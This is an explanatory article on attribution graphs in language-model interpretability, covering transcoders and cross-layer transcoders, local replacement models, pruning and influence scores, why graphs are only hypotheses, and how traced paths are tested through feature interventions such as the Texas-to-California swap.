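# What attribution graphs can and cannot establish about a language model's computation

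## What is an attribution graph?

An attribution graph maps the steps by which a language model appears to have produced one output on one prompt. Its nodes stand for the words of the prompt, concepts that became active inside the model, and words the model might produce next. Each arrow between nodes has a number showing how strongly one node increased or decreased another's value. The method comes from mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to describe a neural network's internal computations in terms a person can follow. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, March 2025), from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, set out the method and tried it on a small 18-layer research model. A companion paper applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then a frontier model.

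To make an attribution graph, researchers first train a second network that is easier to interpret to imitate part of the language model under study (the underlying model). The graph describes this second network rather than the underlying model itself. Researchers take this extra step because of how language models are built.

### The parts of a transformer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token position, it holds a vector, which is a long list of numbers. The vector starts as an embedding the model learned for that token, then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. The vector at any depth is therefore the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers, and researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the final layer, the model turns the vector at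 the last position into a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. It then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a transformer layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). In a 2024 paper, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write the work of one layer at one token position as two additions:

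$$x_{\text{mid}} = x_{\text{pre}} + \sum_{h} \text{attn}_h(x_{\text{pre}})$$

$$x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

Attention is the only part of the model that moves information from one position to another. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head has two circuits. For each position, the QK circuit (for "query" and "key") computes how much weight to put on that position and on each earlier one. These weights form the attention pattern. The OV circuit ("output" and "value") determines what the head copies from those positions and in what form. Computing the pattern is nonlinear, but once the pattern is fixed, the copying is linear, so doubling what is at the source doubles what arrives at the destination.

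The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, passes each of the resulting numbers through a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to get its output. The numbers in the middle are the neurons. The model also repeatedly rescales its vectors by dividing each one by a measure of its size. This step, called normalisation, is also nonlinear.

### From neurons to features

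Neurons are hard to interpret, though they look like the obvious units for an explanation. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the main open-source tool for making these graphs, gives two reasons. A neuron is usually polysemantic, which means it responds to many unrelated concepts. It is also seldom exactly zero, so it is difficult to tell when it is "on". The usual explanation for polysemanticity is superposition, in which a model spreads each concept across many neurons because it needs to represent far more concepts than it has neurons.

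Sparse dictionary learning is meant to separate concepts that a model spreads across many neurons. Researchers train an auxiliary network with a very wide middle layer, often at least 32 times as wide as its input vector, and penalise it for using many units at once. The units of this middle layer are called features. Only a few are active on any input, and many have a meaning that a person can name. To find that meaning, researchers run the dictionary over a large body of text, collect the passages where the feature is most active, and check which output tokens it promotes. The weights alone can also suggest a meaning. Dunefsky and colleagues found a feature in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, whose strongest direct inputs were word pieces such as "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski", and they took it to be a feature for European, mainly Polish, surnames.

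The most common kind of dictionary, the sparse autoencoder, takes a vector and reconstructs the same vector. That gives a list of concepts present at one point in the model, but it leaves the MLP between two such points as opaque as before. A transcoder takes the vector that enters an MLP and reproduces the vector that leaves it. It stands in for the computation itself. In the notation of Dunefsky and colleagues:

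$$z(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Each feature has two vectors. Its encoder vector, a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, determines how active the feature is on a given input. Its decoder vector, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, is what the feature adds to the residual stream, scaled by that activity. Training minimises the squared difference between the transcoder's output and the MLP's, plus a penalty on the total activation. The features in the wide middle layer seem no harder to interpret than those of sparse autoencoders. In a blind comparison on a 410-million-parameter model, the researchers found a clear pattern in 41 of 50 random transcoder features and 38 of 50 autoencoder features.

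Attribution graphs grew out of work by Dunefsky and colleagues, who replaced MLPs with transcoders. They showed that the direct effect of one feature on a feature in a later layer at the same position is then the earlier feature's activation times a number that depends only on the weights. They traced these effects backwards to assemble circuits. Ameisen and colleagues kept this approach but used a different kind of transcoder, added nodes for the transcoder's errors, and pruned the graph as a whole instead of greedily at each step.

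### The cross-layer transcoder

The simplest arrangement is to train a separate transcoder for each MLP, called a per-layer transcoder (PLT). Models often amplify the same information in layer after layer, and PLTs represent each round of amplification with a new feature, which makes their graphs repetitive. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found that the PLT graph contained a path of length seven with only Copenhagen features.

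Their remedy is the cross-layer transcoder, or CLT. A CLT feature reads the residual stream at one layer, like any transcoder feature, but it may write to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. If $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the activations of that layer's features are

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell})$$

where JumpReLU passes a number through unchanged if it lies above a threshold and returns zero otherwise. The reconstruction of the MLP output $y^{\ell}$ adds up contributions from the features of that layer and all earlier ones:

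$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

So a feature has one encoder vector and a whole family of decoder vectors, one for each layer it can write to. Training minimises the sum of two losses. The first is reconstruction error, summed over layers:

$$L_{\text{MSE}} = \sum_{\ell} \lVert \hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell} \rVert^2$$

The second penalises activity:

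$$L_{\text{sparsity}} = \lambda \sum_{\ell} \sum_{i} \tanh\!\left(c \cdot \lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell} \rVert \cdot a_i^{\ell}\right)$$

Here $i$ indexes the features of a layer, $W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}$ is all the decoder vectors of feature $i$ concatenated, and $\lambda$ and $c$ are constants that the researchers choose. The function tanh rises from zero and levels off at one, so a strongly active feature adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one, and the penalty is close to a count of the active features. Multiplying by the length of the decoder vectors prevents the network from lowering the penalty by shrinking all its activations and enlarging its decoders to match.

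The largest CLT for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, of which 88 were active on an average token. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million, with 235 active. Both reproduced the MLPs imperfectly, with a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Haiku.

In the Copenhagen example, the CLT collapses the whole chain into first-layer features, making the graph much shorter. But a jump from layer 1 to layer 9 may replace a chain that exists in the underlying model, which is one way a substitute can reach the right output by the wrong steps. CLTs also take more compute to train. For the same number of features, a CLT has about L/2 times as many decoder parameters as a PLT, where L is the number of layers in the model (about nine times as many for 18 layers). Ameisen and colleagues note that graphs can also be built from PLTs or even raw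 neurons. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode compared CLTs and PLTs on GPT-2 in a joint post. They found that CLTs generally did better even with roughly equal numbers of parameters, though PLTs were not dramatically worse.

### The replacement model and its local version

The replacement model is the underlying model with each layer's MLP output replaced by a trained transcoder's reconstruction of it. Attention runs as usual. The result is a working language model with features in place of MLP neurons, but it is a mediocre copy. With the largest CLT for the 18-layer model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the underlying model's on 50% of test prompts. To leave out trivial prompts, the researchers had picked ones that the underlying model gets right with less than 80% confidence. Small reconstruction errors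 at one layer change the input to the next, and they compound from layer to layer.

A copy that gives a different answer half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore give up on a copy that works everywhere and fit one to a single prompt, the local replacement model. They run the underlying model on the prompt once, record what happens, and make three changes to the replacement model:

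- They freeze the attention patterns at the values they had in the underlying model, so that each head copies from the same places with the same weights.
- They freeze the normalisation denominators, the numbers by which the model divides its vectors.
- They add the reconstruction errors back in. At each layer and position they take the difference between the MLP's true output and the transcoder's reconstruction, and insert it as a constant.

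On this one prompt, the local replacement model now matches every activation and logit of the underlying model exactly, because the researchers have added back whatever was missing. The match isn't guaranteed to hold when something changes, which is why Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation of a function. For example, a change at layer 3 of the underlying model alters what the MLP at layer 8 computes, including the part the transcoder failed to capture. The local replacement model represents that part with an error term, which stays constant even when layer 3 changes.

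A second reason for freezing the attention patterns and normalisation is to make the effect of one feature on another linear. The underlying model's nonlinear parts were attention patterns, normalisation and MLPs. Freezing turns the first two into constants, and features replace the MLPs. The only nonlinearity left is the threshold inside each feature. Between one feature's output and the next feature's input there is only addition and multiplication by fixed numbers, so we can calculate exactly how much the output contributes to the input.

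### Nodes, edges and a small example

The attribution graph is a record of these contributions on the chosen prompt. It has four types of node:

- embedding nodes, one for each token of the prompt;
- feature nodes, one for each feature that is active at a given position (a feature active at two positions gets two nodes);
- error nodes, one for each layer and position, which hold the part of the MLP output that the transcoder failed to reproduce;
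- output nodes, one for each likely next token. The circuit-tracer library takes the ten likeliest tokens, or fewer if fewer already make up 95% of the probability.

Edges run from embedding, feature and error nodes to feature and output nodes. An error node is a constant with no incoming edges, so the graph does not show where its value came from.

The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ has the weight

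$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source on this prompt and $w_{s \to t}$ is the virtual weight between the two. The word "virtual" is there because no single connection in the underlying model has this value. It is the sum over every direct route from $s$ to $t$, either straight up the residual stream or through the OV circuits of attention heads. Routes through other features do not count, since those features have edges of their own. For two PLT features at the same position with no attention involved, the virtual weight is simply the dot product of the source's decoder vector and the target's encoder vector, up to the frozen rescaling. It is large when the source writes in the direction to which the target responds. Each step through an attention head multiplies in the head's frozen attention weight and its OV matrix. For CLT features the full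 expression is

$$w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\right)^{\!T} J_{\ell \to \ell_t}\, W_{\text{enc},t}^{\ell_t}$$

with $\ell_s$ and $\ell_t$ the layers of source and target. The sum collects everything the source writes before the target's layer. $J$ is the Jacobian, a matrix that describes how a change in the residual stream at one place carries over to a later place when all the nonlinear parts are frozen. In practice software obtains all the edges into one target with a single backward pass through the model, the same operation that computes gradients in training, and repeats this for each target. Embedding and error nodes have no activation to multiply by, so their edges are just their own vectors, carried through $J$ and compared with the target's encoder.

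Adding up all the edges into a feature gives its preactivation, the number that goes into the threshold. Suppose a feature has three incoming edges. One comes from an earlier feature with activation 3 and virtual weight 0.5, which makes +1.5. An error node supplies +0.8. A third source, which inhibits the feature, supplies −0.3. The preactivation is

$$1.5 + 0.8 - 0.3 = 2.0$$

and if the feature's threshold lies below that, say at 0.5, its activation is also 2.0. This value then enters the feature's own outgoing edges. With a virtual weight of 0.4 to the logit of some token, the feature raises that logit directly by 0.8.

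We can work backwards to find out why the feature was active. The +1.5 comes from an earlier feature, which has incoming edges of its own, while the +0.8 can't be traced back any further. If the inhibiting edge had been −2.5, the preactivation would have been −0.2, so the feature would have stayed off and would normally not appear in the graph.

The edges into a feature add up to its preactivation, not its activation. *DifFRACT* (2026), which extends the method from language models to diffusion models, explains that this matters because the preactivation is a sum of contributions from its sources and can be divided among them exactly. The preactivation also remains informative when the feature is off. The activation has already passed through the threshold, so when contributions of +1 and −3 leave a feature at zero, there is no sensible way to split that zero between them.

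The edges cover what attention heads carried from one position to another, but not why the heads attended to those positions. The QK circuits determine where heads attend, and freezing the attention patterns leaves that computation out of the graph.

### Pruning and supernodes

A complete graph is too big to read. With about a hundred active features at each token position, even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. The software therefore prunes the graph, first scoring each node by its influence on the output through all paths, whether they raise or lower it. It keeps the highest-scoring nodes that together account for 80% of the total influence. It then does much the same for the edges among those nodes, keeping about 98% of their influence. In experiments by Ameisen and colleagues, pruning typically left a tenth of the nodes and one five-hundredth of the edges.

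They describe the cut-offs as arbitrary, a compromise between keeping the important paths and keeping the graph simple enough for a person to understand. The size of a published graph depends partly on these settings. For a prompt about an invented "International Advanced Security Group", the graph had 236 nodes when the node threshold was 95%, 55 at the default of 80%, and 27 at 70%. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) uses different settings. It first limits the graph to the 4,096 most influential features, then keeps 80% of node influence and 95% of edge influence.

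The remaining graph is still dense, often with hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, and the rest of the work is mostly manual. A researcher labels each important feature. Features in the early layers tend to respond to particular tokens, and those in the late layers tend to promote particular tokens, so both are fairly easy to label. Features in the middle layers are more abstract and take longer. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automatically generated labels but generally found human-written ones more reliable.

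The researcher then merges features that seem to play the same role on the prompt into a supernode. For example, *Circuit Tracing* examines the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG". Three features are active on the word "Digital". They respond to the word in different cases and contexts, but only the initial D matters for an acronym, and all three have positive edges to the same later nodes, so the researcher merges them into one supernode. After similar mergers, the graph shows three main paths, which start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path runs through features that promote the word's first letter in the right place, then through features that promote "DAG", and on to the output. "National" has hardly any influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly on the attention patterns, which the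 graph does not explain.

There is no fixed rule for forming a supernode. Researchers may group features because they are active in similar contexts, promote similar tokens, or have similar edges, depending on the mechanism they want to describe. They usually want the members to promote one another and to push later nodes in the same direction. A member may not have a clear meaning by itself. For example, in a graph for the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the Michael Jordan supernode includes a feature that is more active on the word "synergy" than on the name. Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering features automatically and found that no single method covered all the groupings they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering technique to reduce the manual work, but Hanna and colleagues, writing in the same month,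 still called both labelling and grouping highly manual. The box-and-arrow diagrams in papers are made at this stage, so they contain a good deal of human judgement that the underlying computed graph does not.

### Who can make one

At first only Anthropic had the code. In May 2025 it released circuit-tracer, an open-source library written by Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, two members of its fellowship programme. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), the group Decode Research added the method to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features. Anyone can type a prompt there to make a graph, without writing code. Lindsey and colleagues report that visitors had made more than 7,000 graphs by the time their joint post appeared. Users with some programming experience can run circuit-tracer on a small model with a free online GPU. EleutherAI, a non-profit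 research group, wrote a separate open library, Attribute, and the company Goodfire built an internal version to study GPT-2.

The harder requirement is a set of transcoders for the model, one for every MLP. When Hanna and colleagues described the library in November 2025, it worked with models of up to 14 billion parameters. The *circuit-tracer* page on PyPI now also lists PLTs for Google's Gemma-3 models, which go up to 27 billion, and a CLT for OpenAI's open 20-billion-parameter model. Outsiders cannot make graphs for closed commercial models, since the method needs the weights. Even for open models, transcoders quickly become scarcer as model size increases. Hanna and Ameisen, in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), give the lack of open transcoders for large models as the reason so little work of this kind has been done on them.

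Training new transcoders has become easier, at least for small models. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) presents an open library that handles the whole process, from training a CLT to displaying the finished graph, and uses circuit-tracer to compute the edges. They trained a CLT with 65,536 features per layer for Llama-3.2-1B, a 16-layer model from Meta, in 17 hours on one machine with eight H100 GPUs. The compute required rises steeply for larger models and CLTs. Ameisen and colleagues estimated about 210 H100 GPU-hours for a CLT with 2 million features on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, and more than 3,800 for one with 5 million features on the 9-billion-parameter version.

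Researchers have also begun to extend the graphs. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains PLTs for a Gemma model that takes images as well as text, and computes edges with the same formula. Neuronpedia now offers a variant from the OpenMOSS group that includes attention features and traces the QK circuits that the standard graph leaves out.

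## What does a graph establish by construction, and what does it leave as a hypothesis?

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the attribution graph for this answer, a path leads from Dallas features to Texas features and on to features that promote "Austin". Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the companion paper to *Circuit Tracing*, use it as their introductory example. A reader could take the path to mean any of four things:

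- In the local replacement model, on this prompt, the Dallas features added a certain amount to the input of the Texas features, which added a certain amount to the input of the "Austin" features.
- Haiku itself worked out "Texas" on its way to "Austin" when it processed this sentence.
- Haiku finds state capitals this way in general, for other cities and other wordings.
- The features in the middle of the path represent Texas.

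The arithmetic of the local replacement model is certain, but the claims about Haiku's steps, its general method and the meaning of the features can all be false even when every number in the graph is correct. One of these claims can also be false while another is true. Haiku might represent Texas on this prompt and still get "Austin" from a memorised link with Dallas. The graph contains direct positive edges from Dallas features to "Austin" features, and Lindsey and colleagues conclude that a shortcut of this kind operates alongside the two-step reasoning. Or Haiku might take both steps here but answer a more familiar question about Texas from memory.

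### What the arithmetic guarantees

The sums in a graph are exact as long as the attention patterns and normalisation stay frozen. Repeating the calculation with the same model, transcoder and prompt gives the same numbers. Using a different transcoder gives a different graph, whose sums are also exact.

Ameisen and colleagues report that, for one prompt about an analogy between capital cities, the average path length from the prompt to the output is 2.3 in the CLT graph and 3.7 in the PLT graph. The arithmetic is correct in both, so we can't use it to determine which graph is closer to the steps the model took.

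### Why a matching output is no evidence

It is tempting to count the local replacement model's exact match with the underlying model in its favour, but the error terms force it. With $y$ for the true output of an MLP and $\hat{y}$ for the transcoder's reconstruction, the local replacement model uses

$$\hat{y} + (y - \hat{y}) = y$$

This holds for any $\hat{y}$. A transcoder with random weights would give the same perfect match, but with larger errors. A transcoder that always outputs zero would also match perfectly, but its features would affect nothing and the error nodes would supply every MLP output.

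The correction makes the graph match the model's output, but it hides how much of that output the features explain. Ameisen and colleagues measure this with a replacement score, which is roughly the share of influence on the output that comes from the prompt's tokens through features rather than from error nodes. The 18-layer model completes "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone". The CLT and PLT graphs both match this output exactly, but the score was 0.61 with the CLT and 0.37 with the PLTs.

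*Circuit-Diff* (2026) shows the same thing with an outdated transcoder. The researchers edited a model's weights to change a single fact, then made graphs of the edited model with a CLT trained before the edit. On prompts about the changed fact, the median replacement score fell by about 0.3. The completeness score, which is more lenient because it gives partial credit to nodes that get only some of their input from errors, fell by only about 0.06. Neither score moved much on prompts about neighbouring facts. The researchers think the error nodes absorbed what the old CLT could no longer model. Because of those nodes, the output would have matched perfectly both before and after the edit.

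A match without error terms is more informative because it can fail, as it did on half of the test prompts for the 18-layer model. In an image generator, *DifFRACT* replaced all 32 MLPs it studied with transcoders and added no corrections. The generated images kept their overall composition but differed in textures, small objects and sharp edges.

Even a perfect score without corrections would not establish which mechanism the model uses. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that comparing outputs cannot distinguish two mechanisms that always produce the same output.

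### The comparison with a Taylor approximation

A Taylor approximation replaces a complicated function with a simpler one that agrees with it at a chosen point. Near zero, $1 + x$ approximates $e^x$ well. Both equal 1 at $x = 0$, and at $x = 0.1$ they are close, at 1.1 and about 1.105, but at $x = 2$ they are 3 and about 7.39. Ameisen and colleagues draw this comparison, with the prompt as the chosen point and any change to the model's internal state as a move away from it. They call the degree to which the two models respond alike to such changes mechanistic faithfulness, and they say the method does not guarantee it.

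The approximation $1 + x$ stays accurate near zero because it matches both the value and the slope of $e^x$ there. The local replacement model matches the original model's values on the prompt, but its construction doesn't force the slopes to match. Suppose an MLP computes $3x$ and its transcoder has learned $x + 3$. At $x = 2$, the MLP gives 6 and the transcoder gives 5, so an error term of 1 makes up the difference. If an earlier change raises $x$ to 3, the MLP gives 9, but the transcoder plus the fixed error term gives 7. A transcoder that had learned $x + 4$ would have no error at $x = 2$, but it would also give 7 at $x = 3$.

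Real transcoders have this problem too. An MLP's Jacobian is the table of its slopes, which give how much each output number changes for a small change in each input number. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared the Jacobians of PLTs with those of the MLPs they replace in Gemma 3 4B, a Google model. The similarity was about 0.3, where 1 means that the slopes have the same pattern and 0 means that they are unrelated. That is a poor match for transcoders trained to reproduce the MLPs' outputs. The measure covers small changes in every direction, including many that may never matter to the model, so the result doesn't mean that 70% of edges are wrong. The researchers also did not test the larger, deliberate changes made in an intervention. But an edge describes how one feature responds to another, so it depends on the slopes, and reproducing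 the outputs well is weak evidence that the slopes are right.

### Influence and cancellation

The edges describe direct effects only. To rank nodes by their total contribution, Ameisen and colleagues use the influence score that also decides which nodes survive pruning. They take the absolute value of every edge and divide it by the sum of the absolute values of all edges into the same target:

$$A_{ts} = \frac{|A_{s \to t}|}{\sum_r |A_{r \to t}|}$$

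$A_{ts}$ is the share of target $t$'s input, in absolute value, that comes from source $s$. For a feature with incoming edges of +1.5, +0.8 and −0.3, the shares are 0.577, 0.308 and 0.115, so even the inhibiting source gets a positive share.

Multiplying the shares along a path gives the strength of that path. The matrix $A^2$ contains the total strength of all two-step paths between each pair of nodes, $A^3$ the total for three-step paths, and so on. Adding them up gives the influence matrix:

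$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix. The sum ends because edges only run forwards through the model, so no path is longer than the graph is deep. Each entry of $B$ can be read as a probability. If a walk starts at the target $t$ and goes backwards, choosing among the incoming edges in proportion to their shares, the influence of $s$ on $t$ is the probability that the walk passes through $s$, so it can't exceed 1. A node's overall score is its average influence on the output nodes, weighted by the probability of each output token.

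Because the formula ignores signs, a node can have a high score and no net effect. Take a source that is the only input to two features, F and G. F has an edge of +2 to the output and G has an edge of −2, and the output has no other inputs. The source supplies all of the input to F and all of the input to G, so both of those shares are 1. F and G each supply half of the output's input in absolute terms. The influence of the source on the output is

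$$1 \times 0.5 + 1 \times 0.5 = 1$$

which is the maximum. Now ablate the source, which means removing its contribution, for example by setting its activation to zero. F and G both switch off. The output loses +2 and −2, and its logit stays exactly where it was.

Ameisen and colleagues mention a variant that sets negative edges to zero instead of taking absolute values. That variant doesn't help here, because F becomes the only input to the output and the source still scores 1.

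Exact cancellation is probably rare in a real model, but partial cancellation is easy to find. Lindsey and colleagues found features in Haiku's late layers that are active just before a likely token and reduce its logit, including one that lowers the logit of "Austin" when "Austin" is the likely next word. If a source promotes both that feature and the "say Austin" features, its influence counts both effects as positive, although they push the logit in opposite directions. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) reports the same problem in a related method that scores a model's individual weights. Zeroing the 10,000 weights with the highest absolute scores did more damage than zeroing comparable random weights in 16 of 18 conditions, so the ranking was informative, but it could also select weights with opposing effects.

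Ignoring signs makes sense for pruning. A signed total would give the source in the example a score of zero and remove it from the graph, so the researcher would never see that two strong paths were cancelling out. Influence also predicts the effects of ablation better than simpler scores do. But a high score means only that strong paths run through a node. To find the net effect, we have to look at the signs and then ablate the node.

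### Attribution and causal effect

Attribution divides up an existing sum, whereas a causal effect is the difference between a run with the component and a run without it. The two can differ even inside the local replacement model, where all the arithmetic is exact, because every feature has a threshold.

Suppose a feature with a threshold of 1.5 receives 1.2 from one source and 0.9 from another. The total is 2.1, so the feature is active at 2.1, with 57% of the attribution going to the first source and 43% to the second. But removing either source switches the feature off completely, because the remaining input is below the threshold, so each source has a causal effect of 100%.

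If the threshold had been 0.5, removing the smaller input would have left the feature active at 1.2, a loss of 43%. Attribution and ablation agree as long as the change doesn't move the feature across its threshold, and we can't determine from the edge weight alone whether it will.

A source can also have an effect that no edge represents. For example, if a source contributes −2.5 to a feature's preactivation and leaves it at −0.2, the feature is inactive and doesn't appear in the graph. Ablating that source raises the preactivation to 2.3, which may activate a feature the researcher didn't know was involved.

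A feature can also contribute to an output that the model would have produced without it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* studies how Qwen-3 models choose between "a" and "an" before the name of a profession. The graphs contained roughly as many features for the planned word, such as "accountant", when the right article was "a" as when it was "an". Setting these features to zero hurt the models' performance only when the right article was "an". Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning matters more for "an", the rarer article, because the models have to overcome their default of "a".

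A gap can also arise in the underlying model because an ablation can change both the attention patterns and the part of each MLP's output that the graph treats as a fixed error.

### The meaning of the labels

The numbers in a graph would be the same even if every label were wrong. Lindsey and colleagues describe their labels as very rough. One of the Texas features in the Dallas example responds to text about law and government in Texas, which is much narrower than "Texas".

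Arithmetic is one of the few areas where researchers can check a feature's label completely, because they can run the model on every problem of a given kind. Ameisen and colleagues did this for all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and found numerous mistakes in the labels they had based on text examples alone. For example, they had taken one feature to represent sums that end in 5, but it responds when one number ends in 6 and the other ends in 9. In text, a number ending in 5 tends to follow such a pair, so the two descriptions are easy to confuse, but they imply different steps in the computation. A feature for sums ending in 5 would hold part of the result, while this one detects a combination of inputs from which the model still has to get the result. Ameisen and colleagues expect labelling to be much harder for something like refusals, where no complete list of cases exists.

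It is also uncertain whether a feature corresponds to anything definite in the model. For one layer of Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. Of the roughly 256,000 features in each transcoder, only about 20,400 had a close match in the other, and these made up about a fifth of all feature activations. The test is strict, because both transcoders could represent the same concept but divide it among features differently. Still, many of the graph's nodes would be different if it were redrawn with a retrained transcoder.

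### Why the method's authors call graphs hypotheses

Ameisen and colleagues describe attribution graphs as a tool for generating hypotheses about specific mechanisms, such as "Feature A activates Feature B, which increases the likelihood of Token X". Lindsey and colleagues write that the graphs cannot support conclusions about Haiku with certainty, because they come from a replacement model. They present their case studies as existence proofs, which give evidence that a mechanism operates in some contexts but don't guarantee that it operates in others.

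A hypothesis of this kind is still useful, because nobody could guess which few of the CLT's millions of features to test. The Dallas graph narrows them down to a handful of groups and gives us a prediction that could easily be wrong. If Haiku gets to "Austin" through "Texas", then replacing the Texas features with California ones should change its answer to "Sacramento". The way the graph is built doesn't guarantee that change. Lindsey and colleagues made the swap, and Haiku did answer "Sacramento". Šekrst and Geld think the hypothesis became a finding only with this result.

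## How is a traced path tested on the model itself?

Researchers test a path by altering one part of it inside the underlying model and checking whether the later parts respond as the graph predicts. Replacing Texas with California in Haiku was one such intervention. On the same prompt, Lindsey and colleagues also ran interventions that only suppressed features, and these are easier to follow step by step.

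Testing a path starts with choosing which groups of features, or supernodes, to alter. In the Dallas graph, one route runs from a Dallas supernode to a Texas supernode, and another runs from a "capital" supernode to a "say a capital" supernode. Both routes lead to "say Austin". Lindsey and colleagues chose the labels and groupings before measuring any effects, so they could not regroup features to fit the results.

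The second step is to work out what the graph predicts. Suppressing the Dallas features should weaken the Texas and "say Austin" features but leave the "say a capital" features unchanged. Suppressing the "capital" features should weaken the "say a capital" and "say Austin" features but leave the Texas features unchanged.

The researchers then run the model on the prompt again with the chosen features set to new values, usually a negative multiple of the old ones, and measure the later features and the output. Haiku itself has no Texas feature to look up, so they apply the CLT's encoder to the residual stream at the feature's layer and express the result as a fraction of the feature's original activation. Both predictions held. Haiku named other state capitals when they suppressed the Dallas features, and gave words that are not capitals when they suppressed the "say a capital" features.

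These predictions are only about direction. The graph has a number for every edge, but Ameisen and colleagues typically alter a whole supernode at once and check whether later supernodes and the output go up or down. They call this validation very coarse and write that, ideally, we should be able to predict how changing any feature at any layer affects any other feature.

### Changing a feature that writes to many layers

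A transcoder feature is not a component of the underlying model, so nobody can switch it off there directly. Researchers change the output of the model's MLPs instead. They record each MLP's output on the unaltered prompt and replace the feature's share of it with some multiple of that share. If $y^{\ell}$ is the recorded output at layer $\ell$, $a_s$ the feature's activation and $M$ the multiple, the new output is

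$$\tilde{y}^{\ell} = y^{\ell} + (M-1)\, a_s\, W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}$$

Setting $M = 1$ changes nothing, setting $M = 0$ removes the feature's contribution, and setting $M = -1$ reverses its sign. The rest of the MLP's output stays the same, including the part that the transcoder failed to reproduce.

For a PLT feature, one such change is enough. An edge from a CLT feature adds up what the feature writes to several layers, so changing only one layer would test only part of the edge. The features in a supernode may also write to different layers. For both reasons, Ameisen and colleagues apply the change over a range of layers.

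Running the model forwards and adding a feature's change at every layer along the way can count the feature's effect twice. Suppose the MLP at layer 2 writes a signal of size 1, and the MLP at layer 3 reads that signal and writes another 1, for a total of 2. A CLT may represent this with a single layer-1 feature that writes 1 to layer 2 and 1 to layer 3. To remove the feature, we subtract 1 at layer 2, which leaves 0. The MLP at layer 3 then has no signal to amplify, so it already writes 0. When we subtract 1 there as well, the total becomes −1, although removing the feature should have left 0. The excess can become large over more layers.

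Constrained patching avoids this. The researchers compute all the altered MLP outputs once, from the values recorded on the unaltered run, and clamp the MLPs in the range to those altered outputs. In the example, the recorded outputs are 1 and 1, so the clamped outputs are 0 and 0 and the total is 0, as it should be. After the last layer of the range, the MLPs compute their outputs normally from the altered residual stream.

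The drawback of clamping is that an MLP with a fixed output can't respond to changes in its input. Suppose the altered feature is in layer 1 and the clamped range covers layers 1 to 5. A feature in layer 3 will change, but most or all of the effects that change should have within the range are lost, because the outputs of the MLPs at layers 4 and 5 are fixed. The range can't cover the whole model, because then no MLP could respond and there would be nothing to test. The researchers have to choose where the range ends, and they never quite measure a feature's entire effect.

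The alternative is iterative patching, in which the software recomputes the features inside the range layer by layer, so they can respond to the change. If two features in layer 2 depend on the altered feature in layer 1, those two change as well, and so do the features that depend on them. At the end of the range, the software puts the resulting residual stream back into the model. This method captures the knock-on effects that constrained patching suppresses, but it has to encode and decode features again at every layer, and errors in one layer can carry into the next.

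When iterative patching agrees with the graph inside the range, that is also little evidence about the underlying model, because the graph comes from the same transcoder that computes the knock-on effects there. Ameisen and colleagues prefer constrained patching for testing edges because it limits indirect effects and makes the intervention more precise.

The circuit-tracer library uses iterative patching by default and offers constrained patching as an option. To intervene, a user identifies a feature by its layer, token position and index and gives it a new value. The library then returns the new logits and feature activations. Hanna and colleagues used constrained patching when they repeated the Texas test on the small open model Gemma-2 2B. They multiplied the Texas features at the Dallas position by −4, set the California features to 10 times their original values, and constrained the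 intervention to layers 16 to 21. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30%.

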